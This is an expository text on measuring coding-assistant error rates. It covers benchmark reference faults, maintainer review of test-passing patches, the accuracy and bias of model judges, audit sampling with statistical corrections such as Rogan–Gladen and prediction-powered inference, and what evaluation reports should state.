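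High agreement doesn't prove that the marks are correct. Suppose the accepted answers to 20 of the 100 questions are outdated, the assistant gives the current method for all 20, and Ana and Ben both mark by the accepted answers. They will reject the same 20 good answers. If they agree on the rest, kappa will be 1 even though a fifth of the marks are wrong. Likewise, the kappa of 0.83 that Kabir's labellers reached doesn't prove that their labels are correct.

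### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers judge AI-written patches to their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All five models are now well out of date.

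METR put each patch on a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they normally would. They accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to one they would merge. METR didn't tell them who had written it. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests within the patches, which favoured the models.

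METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't by itself show that a patch is bad.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24.2 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

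Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Either assumption could be wrong. The human patches are part of these projects' history, so a maintainer may have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. In that case, maintainers reject more than 32% of the good patches they don't recognise, and the models did better than their adjusted scores suggest. If maintainers accepted some bad patches, that would make the adjusted scores too high.

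The 68% is also imprecise, because it rests on only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the model with 34% between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The gap was also 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the wider gap there may come from the project or from that reviewer's standards.

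METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with so few issues the true share of such issues could be as high as 18%. Aggarwal and Hu's two model judges flagged 23% of Verified's tasks as having tests that are too strict. If the tests rejected more valid patches than METR assumed, the gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

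#### Whether "would not merge" means "wrong"

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example wordy or out of keeping with the project's style. A patch with poor style can still be correct, so METR's figure is not an error rate. Wang and colleagues inspected passing patches by three other assistants and judged between about 11% and 31% of them wrong, well below METR's half. Rejections for style may explain much of the difference, although the assistants and the mix of projects also differed.

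A model's merge rate can rise while its error rate stays the same. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

Some of the rejected patches were also close to acceptable. A human developer normally gets comments and revises, whereas each model had one attempt, and METR says its results don't show a limit on what the models can do. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to one they would merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored only about half as well as the tests had suggested, so minor flaws don't fully explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results.

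A researcher who wants an error rate from such a study should ask reviewers separately whether the patch makes the change requested in the issue without breaking anything, and whether they would merge it.

### Model judges that only read the code

Expert time is expensive, and a language model can read an answer in seconds. Crupi and colleagues gave eight models the description of a function and one attempt at writing it, without a reference answer, and asked whether the attempt was correct. They compared the models' verdicts with the results of tests from the CoderEval benchmark.

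They first dropped 86 of the 460 tasks. In 59 of these, the benchmark's own reference program failed the tests, and in the other 27, an empty function or one that returned a fixed value passed. Their results are therefore based on better labels than the benchmark supplied.

GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, agreed with the tests barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. For Python functions, the rates were 35% and 54%. At these error rates, a true gap of ten points between two assistants would appear as about two points in Java and one in Python.

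The judge also rejected 47% of the benchmark's human-written Java reference methods, all of which had passed their tests.

Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the misjudgements by all eight models. When a model accepted wrong code, it had usually missed a bug or lacked information about what the surrounding program required. In 27% of these cases the description itself was ambiguous. When a model rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was that it had reported a fault that didn't exist, for example in a line that wasn't there. The researchers also rewrote correct Java methods without changing what they did, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo, which had accepted the originals, rejected 21% of the rewritten versions.

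#### Choosing between two answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 models as judges on a different task. Each model saw two answers to a programming problem, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, and had to choose the correct one. Each model judged all 5,352 pairs in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 82%. It scored 62% to 69% on the pairs that Jiang and colleagues classed as hard, but they defined difficulty by how many strong judges failed on a pair, so low scores on those pairs are partly a result of the definition. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than other models, most of which scored below 60%. Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second.

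These percentages can't go into the error-rate formula, because choosing between two answers when told that exactly one is right is easier than passing or failing a single answer. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in about 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Strong programmers tend to make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. If a judge misses more of the mistakes made by the better assistant, its scores will favour that assistant.

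#### Labels that sway the judge

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs to test how easily a judge can be swayed. They left the code unchanged but included a short note about the two answers in the judge's instructions. One note called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft.

When the note described the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant, the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, almost always chose the first answer, whichever was right. It chose correctly in 93% of the code-writing pairs where the first answer was right and in 8% of those where the second was.

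The notes also affected a much stronger GPT judge. With the correct answer placed first and no note, it chose correctly in 77% to 83% of cases, depending on the task. Calling the first answer refined raised the judge's accuracy on code-writing pairs from 80% to 89%, and calling that answer long and detailed lowered accuracy to 70%. When the judge had to choose the correct test case, labeling the first answer as coming from a well-known model lowered its accuracy from 77% to 63%. Zhao and colleagues report the notes' effect on this judge only for pairs in which the correct answer came first, so the judge probably gained accuracy from "refined" by trusting the label, not by judging better.

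When one judge, Qwen3-4B, received identical prompts twice, it repeated its verdict for 91% of the code repairs, 84% of the newly written programs and 71% of the tests. Results from small models like this one don't reliably show how stable current models are, but researchers can measure that the same way, by asking every question twice. It also makes sense to remove names and labels from the answers and to show the judge each pair in both orders.

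### Judges from late 2026

Current models judge short programs far better than GPT-4-turbo did. When asked just for a verdict, the six models in Farrag's study accepted 1.0% of buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of correct ones, by the adjudicated labels. But the models differed a lot. By the labels from the earlier audit, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash 1.9%. Most of the bugs had been planted in well-known exercises, and such bugs are easier to judge than the mistakes a strong assistant makes in a large project.

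Shen and colleagues tested the harder case with 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests. Based on the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues and the later recheck of every label, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and didn't see the official fix. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses a reviewer of this kind, so the unflattering results don't serve the company's interest.

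| Judge | Code judged | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Java methods | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Python functions | 54% | 35% |
| Six models, verdict only (Farrag) | Short programs, many with planted bugs | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | Patches that had passed tests | 6% | 45% |
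| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | The same patches | 9% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | The same patches | 11% | 51% |

At low effort, the three Claude models accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong patches. These shares don't apply to wrong patches in general, because the sample excluded any patch that the ordinary tests had caught.

Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can nearly cancel out in the total, as they did in CodeAssay's old tests. According to the strengthened tests, about 17% of the Django patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are wrong. A judge with the error rates of Opus at high effort would report 14%, but about a third of the patches it marked wrong would be correct.

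Many of the accepted "wrong" patches may not be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 later compared each failing test with its issue and judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches. The issue did not require it for 32 and was unclear for 14, and the remaining three patches fail no test. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six patches that lacked required behaviour. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a "wrong" patch, the comments described the defect that the test checks. No person checked the classification of the issues or the comments, so it is uncertain how many of the acceptances were mistakes. Maintainers could settle this by judging the same patches.

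### How a judge repeats a faulty reference

A judge that checks answers against an outdated reference can repeat the reference's mistakes, as StackEval's judge may have done. Removing the reference doesn't fully solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues told their judges to write their own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it. But a model that learned pandas from old Stack Overflow threads may use the outdated `append` in its own answer, and so judge the candidates against the same mistake.

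To measure how much a judge had memorized, Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them. When it reviewed patches, it accepted 71% of the wrong ones in reviews where it relied on the memorized fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have accepted patches because they looked like the memorized fix. But the issues it had memorized may also be harder to review, so the comparison doesn't prove that memorization caused the mistakes.

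Faulty labels can also distort tests of the judges themselves. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code that contains invented names, first tested four leading models as judges on examples that another model had written and nobody had run. On invented imports, where a program loads a package that may not exist, every judge scored below 56%. A judge scored only if it accepted the real version and rejected the invented one, so guessing would give 25%. *Delulu* calls these scores a lower bound because some code labelled as invented was probably valid, and judges were penalised for accepting it. That holds only if the judges don't share the mistakes of the model that wrote the labels, since shared mistakes would raise their scores.

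### When running the code helps

A judge can find out whether a package exists by trying to install it, but can't tell from reading the answer unless it already knows. Similarly, a judge with pandas 2.0 installed can run the `append` line and see the error, regardless of the reference answer.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether code was secure with 61% accuracy when given the source code and 88% when given a record of what happened when a script attacked it. With the record, the model only has to decide whether one attack succeeded, rather than consider everything that could go wrong. The result still depends on somebody trying the right attack, because the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail.

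Running code helps a judge little if the judge could already work out the results. Farrag showed the judges the results of running the examples printed in each task. Measured against the adjudicated labels, this lowered the false rejection rate by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The useful inputs are those the code's author didn't think of, such as the zero in `change_base`.

A judge can also be required to give evidence for its objections. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge sees neither the official tests nor the reference, but it can write and run its own tests. When it rejects a program that compiles, it must supply a short script that produces the input on which the program is supposed to fail. Anyone can then run the program on that input to check the rejection. An acceptance is harder to check, since failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists.

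Documentation should help judges when code calls libraries whose source isn't available. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested judges that explore a project without running its tests, and reports that one of their typical mistakes is guessing what a library function does from its name. A judge that can open the official documentation for the right version doesn't have to guess. Neither Farrag nor Shen and colleagues varied access to documentation, so their experiments can't show how much it helps.

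### Tests, experts and model judges compared

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between running code and only reading it. Running code shows what it does in its real environment, but each task may need its own setup and the results can be brittle. Reading code takes few resources, but the resulting judgments are less reliable and easily swayed by style.

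| | What it can grade | Typical faults | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution tests | Code whose behaviour a program can check | Reject correct code over unstated details; accept code that fails on untested inputs | High to write and set up, then very little per answer | Same mark each time if the software doesn't change, apart from the occasional unstable test |
| Experts | Anything, including explanations and advice | Outdated knowledge, personal taste, tiredness, copying the reference | About 25 minutes per answer for Kabir's labellers | Varies with the question and the instructions; METR's maintainers accepted 68% of human patches already merged |
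| Model judge, reading only | Anything written down | Swayed by labels and order; guesses how libraries behave; repeats the reference | Little more than the price of a model's reply | Qwen3-4B repeated 71% to 91% of its verdicts |
| Model judge, running code | Code, and claims that it can try out | Accepts plausible code that fails on inputs it didn't try | About 1 to 12 cents per patch at high effort in Shen's study, plus the set-up | Claude Opus 5.5 repeated all 20 verdicts in a retest, too few to rule out changes in up to 16% |

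A benchmark maker can also use judges to repair the tests rather than replace them. *CWE-bench* (2026), which asks agents to repair security weaknesses, uses panels of model judges that build each patched project, run the automatic checks and give their own assessment. The makers read the cases where the panel and the checks disagreed. They added checks for incomplete repairs, replaced checks that assumed the structure of the official fix, and corrected the judges' instructions where the judges were at fault. Reading only the disagreements misses any mistake that the panel and the checks share. The published score comes from the automatic checks alone, so other researchers can reproduce it without the judges.

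## Auditing a sample and correcting the score

When each recheck takes about 25 minutes, experts can judge only some of the answers. An automatic grader, such as a set of tests or a model judge, marks all of them. Experts then recheck a random sample of the answers it marked wrong and another of those it marked right. The samples show how often the grader marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, which is enough to correct its total.

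### From 30% to 25.1%

Suppose a grader marks 300 of an assistant's 1,000 answers wrong, so the reported error rate is 30%. Experts draw 100 answers at random from those 300 and another 100 from the 700 that the grader marked right, and judge them without knowing which group each came from. They find that 35 of the first 100 are right and 8 of the second 100 are wrong.

| Grader's mark | Answers | Rechecked | Wrong, according to the experts | Estimated wrong answers in the group |
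|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 100 | 65 | 195 |
| Right | 700 | 100 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 73 | 251 |

The corrected error rate is therefore 25.1%:

**0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.251**

The weights, 0.30 and 0.70, are essential because half of the 200 answers the experts rechecked came from a group that makes up only 30% of the total. The experts found 73 of the 200 wrong, but that unweighted rate of 36.5% gives the group too much weight.

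If the experts had rechecked only failures, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, they would have reported an error rate of 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5%. That figure corrects for the estimated 105 good answers that the grader rejected, but not for the 56 bad ones that it accepted. Rechecking only failures can only lower the error rate, while rechecking only passes can only raise it and would have given 35.6% here.

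The table also gives the grader's error rates. The grader rejected 105 of an estimated 749 right answers, so *f* is 14%, and accepted 56 of 251 wrong ones, so *m* is 22%. Taking these rates directly from the 200 rechecked answers is a serious mistake. In that sample, the grader had rejected 35 of 127 right answers (28%) and accepted 8 of 73 wrong ones (11%). Putting those two figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a true error rate of 4% instead of 25%.

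### The interval

A different sample of 200 would have given slightly different counts. If a share *p* of a group is wrong and experts recheck *n* of its answers, the share they find varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The corrected rate multiplies each group's share by its weight, which multiplies the variance by the weight squared. Because the experts drew the two samples separately, the variances add up:

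- Marked wrong: 0.30² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100 = 0.0002048
- Marked right: 0.70² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 100 = 0.0003606
- Sum: 0.0005654

The square root of the sum is the standard error, 2.4 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.7 points, of the true value. The 95% interval therefore runs from 20.4% to 29.8%, and the 19.5% from the failures-only audit falls below it.

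This calculation treats each group as infinitely large, but the experts have already rechecked a third of the failures and a seventh of the passes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each variance by the share of the group that nobody has rechecked. The interval is then narrower, from 21.0% to 29.2%, and applies to claims about these 1,000 answers. For claims about all questions of the same kind, the interval is wider, from 20.2% to 30.0%, because the choice of the 1,000 questions adds sampling error.

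An ordinary margin of error around the uncorrected 30% would run from 27.2% to 32.8%. It is narrower than any of these because it assumes that all 1,000 of the grader's marks are correct, and it does not include 25.1%.

### How many answers to recheck

If two experts each spend 25 minutes on each of 200 answers, the audit takes about 167 hours of expert time. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many checks, or fewer if the larger sample covers a large share of the answers.

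Changing the verdict on a "right" answer affects the corrected rate more than changing one on a "wrong" answer, because each rechecked pass represents seven answers and each rechecked failure represents three. One changed verdict among the passes moves the corrected rate by 0.7 points. The ideal sample size for each group is proportional to its weight times the square root of p(1 − p), which here means about 86 failures and 114 passes. That split would barely narrow the interval, so an equal split is good enough.

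Splitting checks equally among groups can waste a lot of effort when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when the number was proportional to group size. Most answers were in the high-confidence groups, so the equal split put too many checks into the small groups.

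Auditing a strong assistant requires a larger sample of passes. Suppose the grader marks only 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and experts find no mistakes in 100 of the 950 passes. The variance formula then gives zero for that group, even though up to about 3% of the passes, or 28 answers, could be wrong. That is a lot compared with 50 failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* avoids this false certainty by adding one imaginary correct mark and one imaginary mistake to each count before calculating the interval.

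### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for combining many less reliable measurements with a few trusted ones. The method calculates a rate from all the less reliable measurements, then uses the trusted sample to estimate and correct the error in that rate. In the example, the grader wrongly rejects 10.5% of all answers (0.30 × 0.35) and wrongly accepts 5.6% (0.70 × 0.08). Its 30% rejection rate is therefore 4.9 points too high, and the corrected rate is 25.1%, as before.

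The usual version draws one random sample from all the answers and counts the grader's marks at full weight. With a poor grader, this can give a wider interval than the experts' verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing a weight for the grader's marks, from none to full. For simple right-or-wrong marks, the best weight is about the share of wrong answers among those the grader failed minus the share among those it passed, here 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that using this weight amounts to averaging the experts' verdicts separately for the grader's passes and failures, as the worked example does.

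All four methods below use 200 expert checks on the example's answers, and the margins leave out the small adjustments for group size.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the grader | ±6.0 points |
| Random sample, grader at full weight | ±5.5 points |
| Random sample, grader at the best weight | ±4.8 points |
| 100 from each group, as in the example | ±4.7 points |

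The grader saves fewer expert checks than its accuracy might lead one to expect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study, which is that the share of expert checks saved is roughly the squared correlation between the grader's marks and the truth. In the example, the grader is right about 84% of the answers, but the squared correlation is only 0.36, so 200 checks with the grader give about the same precision as 314 without it.

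The Rogan–Gladen correction uses expert checks less efficiently. It takes only *f* and *m* from the experts' sample and ignores the share of answers they found wrong. By Choi and colleagues' formula, it would need about 74% more expert checks in this example than a random sample with no grader. Choi and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. With this correction, using a judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of 56 judge–model pairs.

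### A separate sample for each assistant

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can still work when the assistant changes. Suppose the same grader, with the same *f* and *m*, marks a better assistant whose true error rate is 10%. It will mark 20.4% of the answers wrong, but only 38% of those will really be wrong, compared with 65% for the first assistant. Reusing the first assistant's 65% and 8% would give a corrected rate of 19.6%, almost double the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 10%, because *f* and *m* don't depend on how many answers are wrong.

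But *f* and *m* often do depend on who wrote the answers, as they did for the text-to-SQL systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests what happens when the same checked sample is used to correct two models' scores. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same sample made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (1 − *f* − *m* was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen).

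Giving each model its own sample and using the PPI++ method put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still excluded the true difference. No correction could be trusted with a judge this bad. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and its quality differed less between the models, the shared sample still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

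Experts should therefore recheck a new sample for every assistant being compared, preferably on the same questions, so that an unusually easy or hard set affects all the assistants alike. This multiplies the work by the number of assistants, which is one reason to compare a few carefully rather than rank many.

### If the experts are wrong

All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the checked sample "gold-standard", and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The 25.1% in the example is therefore the share of answers that these experts would call wrong.

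The error formula applies to experts as well as to other graders. If the experts reject 5% of right answers and accept 5% of wrong ones, the formula puts the true error rate at 22.3%. Checking more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for experts' mistakes too, but this requires measuring those mistakes on answers whose correctness is beyond dispute. If nobody knows how reliable the experts are, a single verdict per answer isn't enough to determine the true rate.

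The audit can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the grader, such as rejecting `concat` because both follow the same outdated answer. If the experts can't decide about five of the 100 passes, counting those as wrong instead of right raises the corrected rate by 3.5 points.

Two further assumptions are easier to satisfy. The experts must choose the sample at random, and nobody may have tuned the grader on it. A team that rewrites a model judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 200 verdicts will underestimate the judge's mistakes on the other 800 answers.

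### Fixing, dropping or flagging a faulty item

Rechecking also reveals faulty questions, references and tests. The benchmark's maker can fix a faulty item, drop it, or keep it with a flag, and each choice affects comparisons with older scores differently. In a hypothetical benchmark, 50 of the 500 tasks are faulty. An assistant passes 390 of the 450 sound tasks and 10 of the faulty ones, and would pass 35 of the 50 if they were fixed. It scores 80% if the faulty tasks still count, 85% if they are fixed, and 86.7% if they are dropped.

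| Choice | Score | Comparing with older scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and flag | 80.0% on all tasks, 86.7% on the sound ones | The score on all tasks stays comparable |
| Drop | 86.7% | Anyone with the old marks for each task can recalculate old scores |
| Fix | 85.0% | Saved answers need regrading if only the reference or tests changed; every assistant must run again if the prompt changed |

Dropping faulty tasks takes little work, but it leaves fewer tasks. It can also make the benchmark easier, especially if people look for faults only where models fail, because removing tasks that every model fails raises every score. Zheng and colleagues, who built the UniCode programming puzzles, examined 115 tasks that no model could solve and dropped nine as ambiguous or badly tested.

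Correcting a reference keeps the subject matter intact, but the new reference has to replace the old one, not be accepted alongside it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two methods on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. When Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only objects that people had found in the image, on the 87% of images where this was possible, accuracy rose by 1.0 point. Under this second method, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes.

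Jin and Zhu's corrections to BIRD also changed marks in both directions. Across the 16 text-to-SQL systems, an average of 16.4 marks out of 100 changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4. Counting only the changes from wrong to right would have made the average gain look about twice as large.

Flagging is the best choice when people have been quoting the old score for years, provided that the maker publishes results for flagged and unflagged items separately. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of factual questions, reports separate results for the 208 questions that passed its audit and the 92 that failed. It notes that a difference in scores between the two groups doesn't show what the faults caused, because the questions that failed may also be harder. The study judged whether questions were valid before looking at the models' results, so that nobody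 could choose repairs to favour a particular model.

### What a report should state

Reporting standards for AI evaluations already cover part of what readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks how many items the model faced, how the evaluators chose them and whether anyone checked the answer key. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* has a checklist for scores from model judges. For a coding assistant, a report should give:

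1. the source of the references, when somebody wrote or last edited them, and how many of them anyone has checked
2. the versions of the language, the libraries and the benchmark, and how the evaluators chose the questions
3. who rechecked what, including how they drew the sample, whether they had seen the reference, how often they agreed and who employs them
4. the reported and corrected error rates side by side, with the grader's false rejection and false acceptance rates for each assistant and the counts behind them
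5. the interval, and which sources of chance it covers
6. what the makers have fixed, dropped or flagged since the last version, and whether they regraded older results

The fifth item would matter even with perfect references. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which estimates how well benchmarks can rank models, puts 13 systems in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, so a gap of a point or two within that group means little.

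The list can be applied to the largest change in Jin and Zhu's study, in which the error rate of the text-to-SQL system CHESS fell from 38% to 19%.

| Item | For CHESS on BIRD |
|---|---|
| References | Human-written queries for 100 questions, drawn at random from the 1,534 in the development set |
| Versions | Systems from BIRD's leaderboard as of August 20, 2025; CHESS uses GPT-4o |
| Who checked what | The authors, with a program built on o3 that examined every question |
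| Both error rates | 38% reported, 19% corrected; the old references rejected 26 of 81 right answers and accepted 7 of 19 wrong ones |
| Interval | About 13% to 28% around the 19%, for the choice of questions alone |
| Changes | 48 of the 100 questions corrected, and every system run again |

Some of the 52 questions that the authors left alone may still be faulty, because in their larger audit of BIRD the program missed 23 of the 161 faulty questions that another team had already found. The interval doesn't allow for this. CHESS also wrote new queries for the second run, but there is some evidence that these were not the main cause of the change. In 12 of the 26 cases where CHESS went from wrong to right, the authors had changed only the reference query, and 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries for those questions matched the corrected reference queries.

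After the authors corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions with help from an o3-based checker, CHESS got 19 of the 100 wrong (95% interval 13% to 28%), down from 38.
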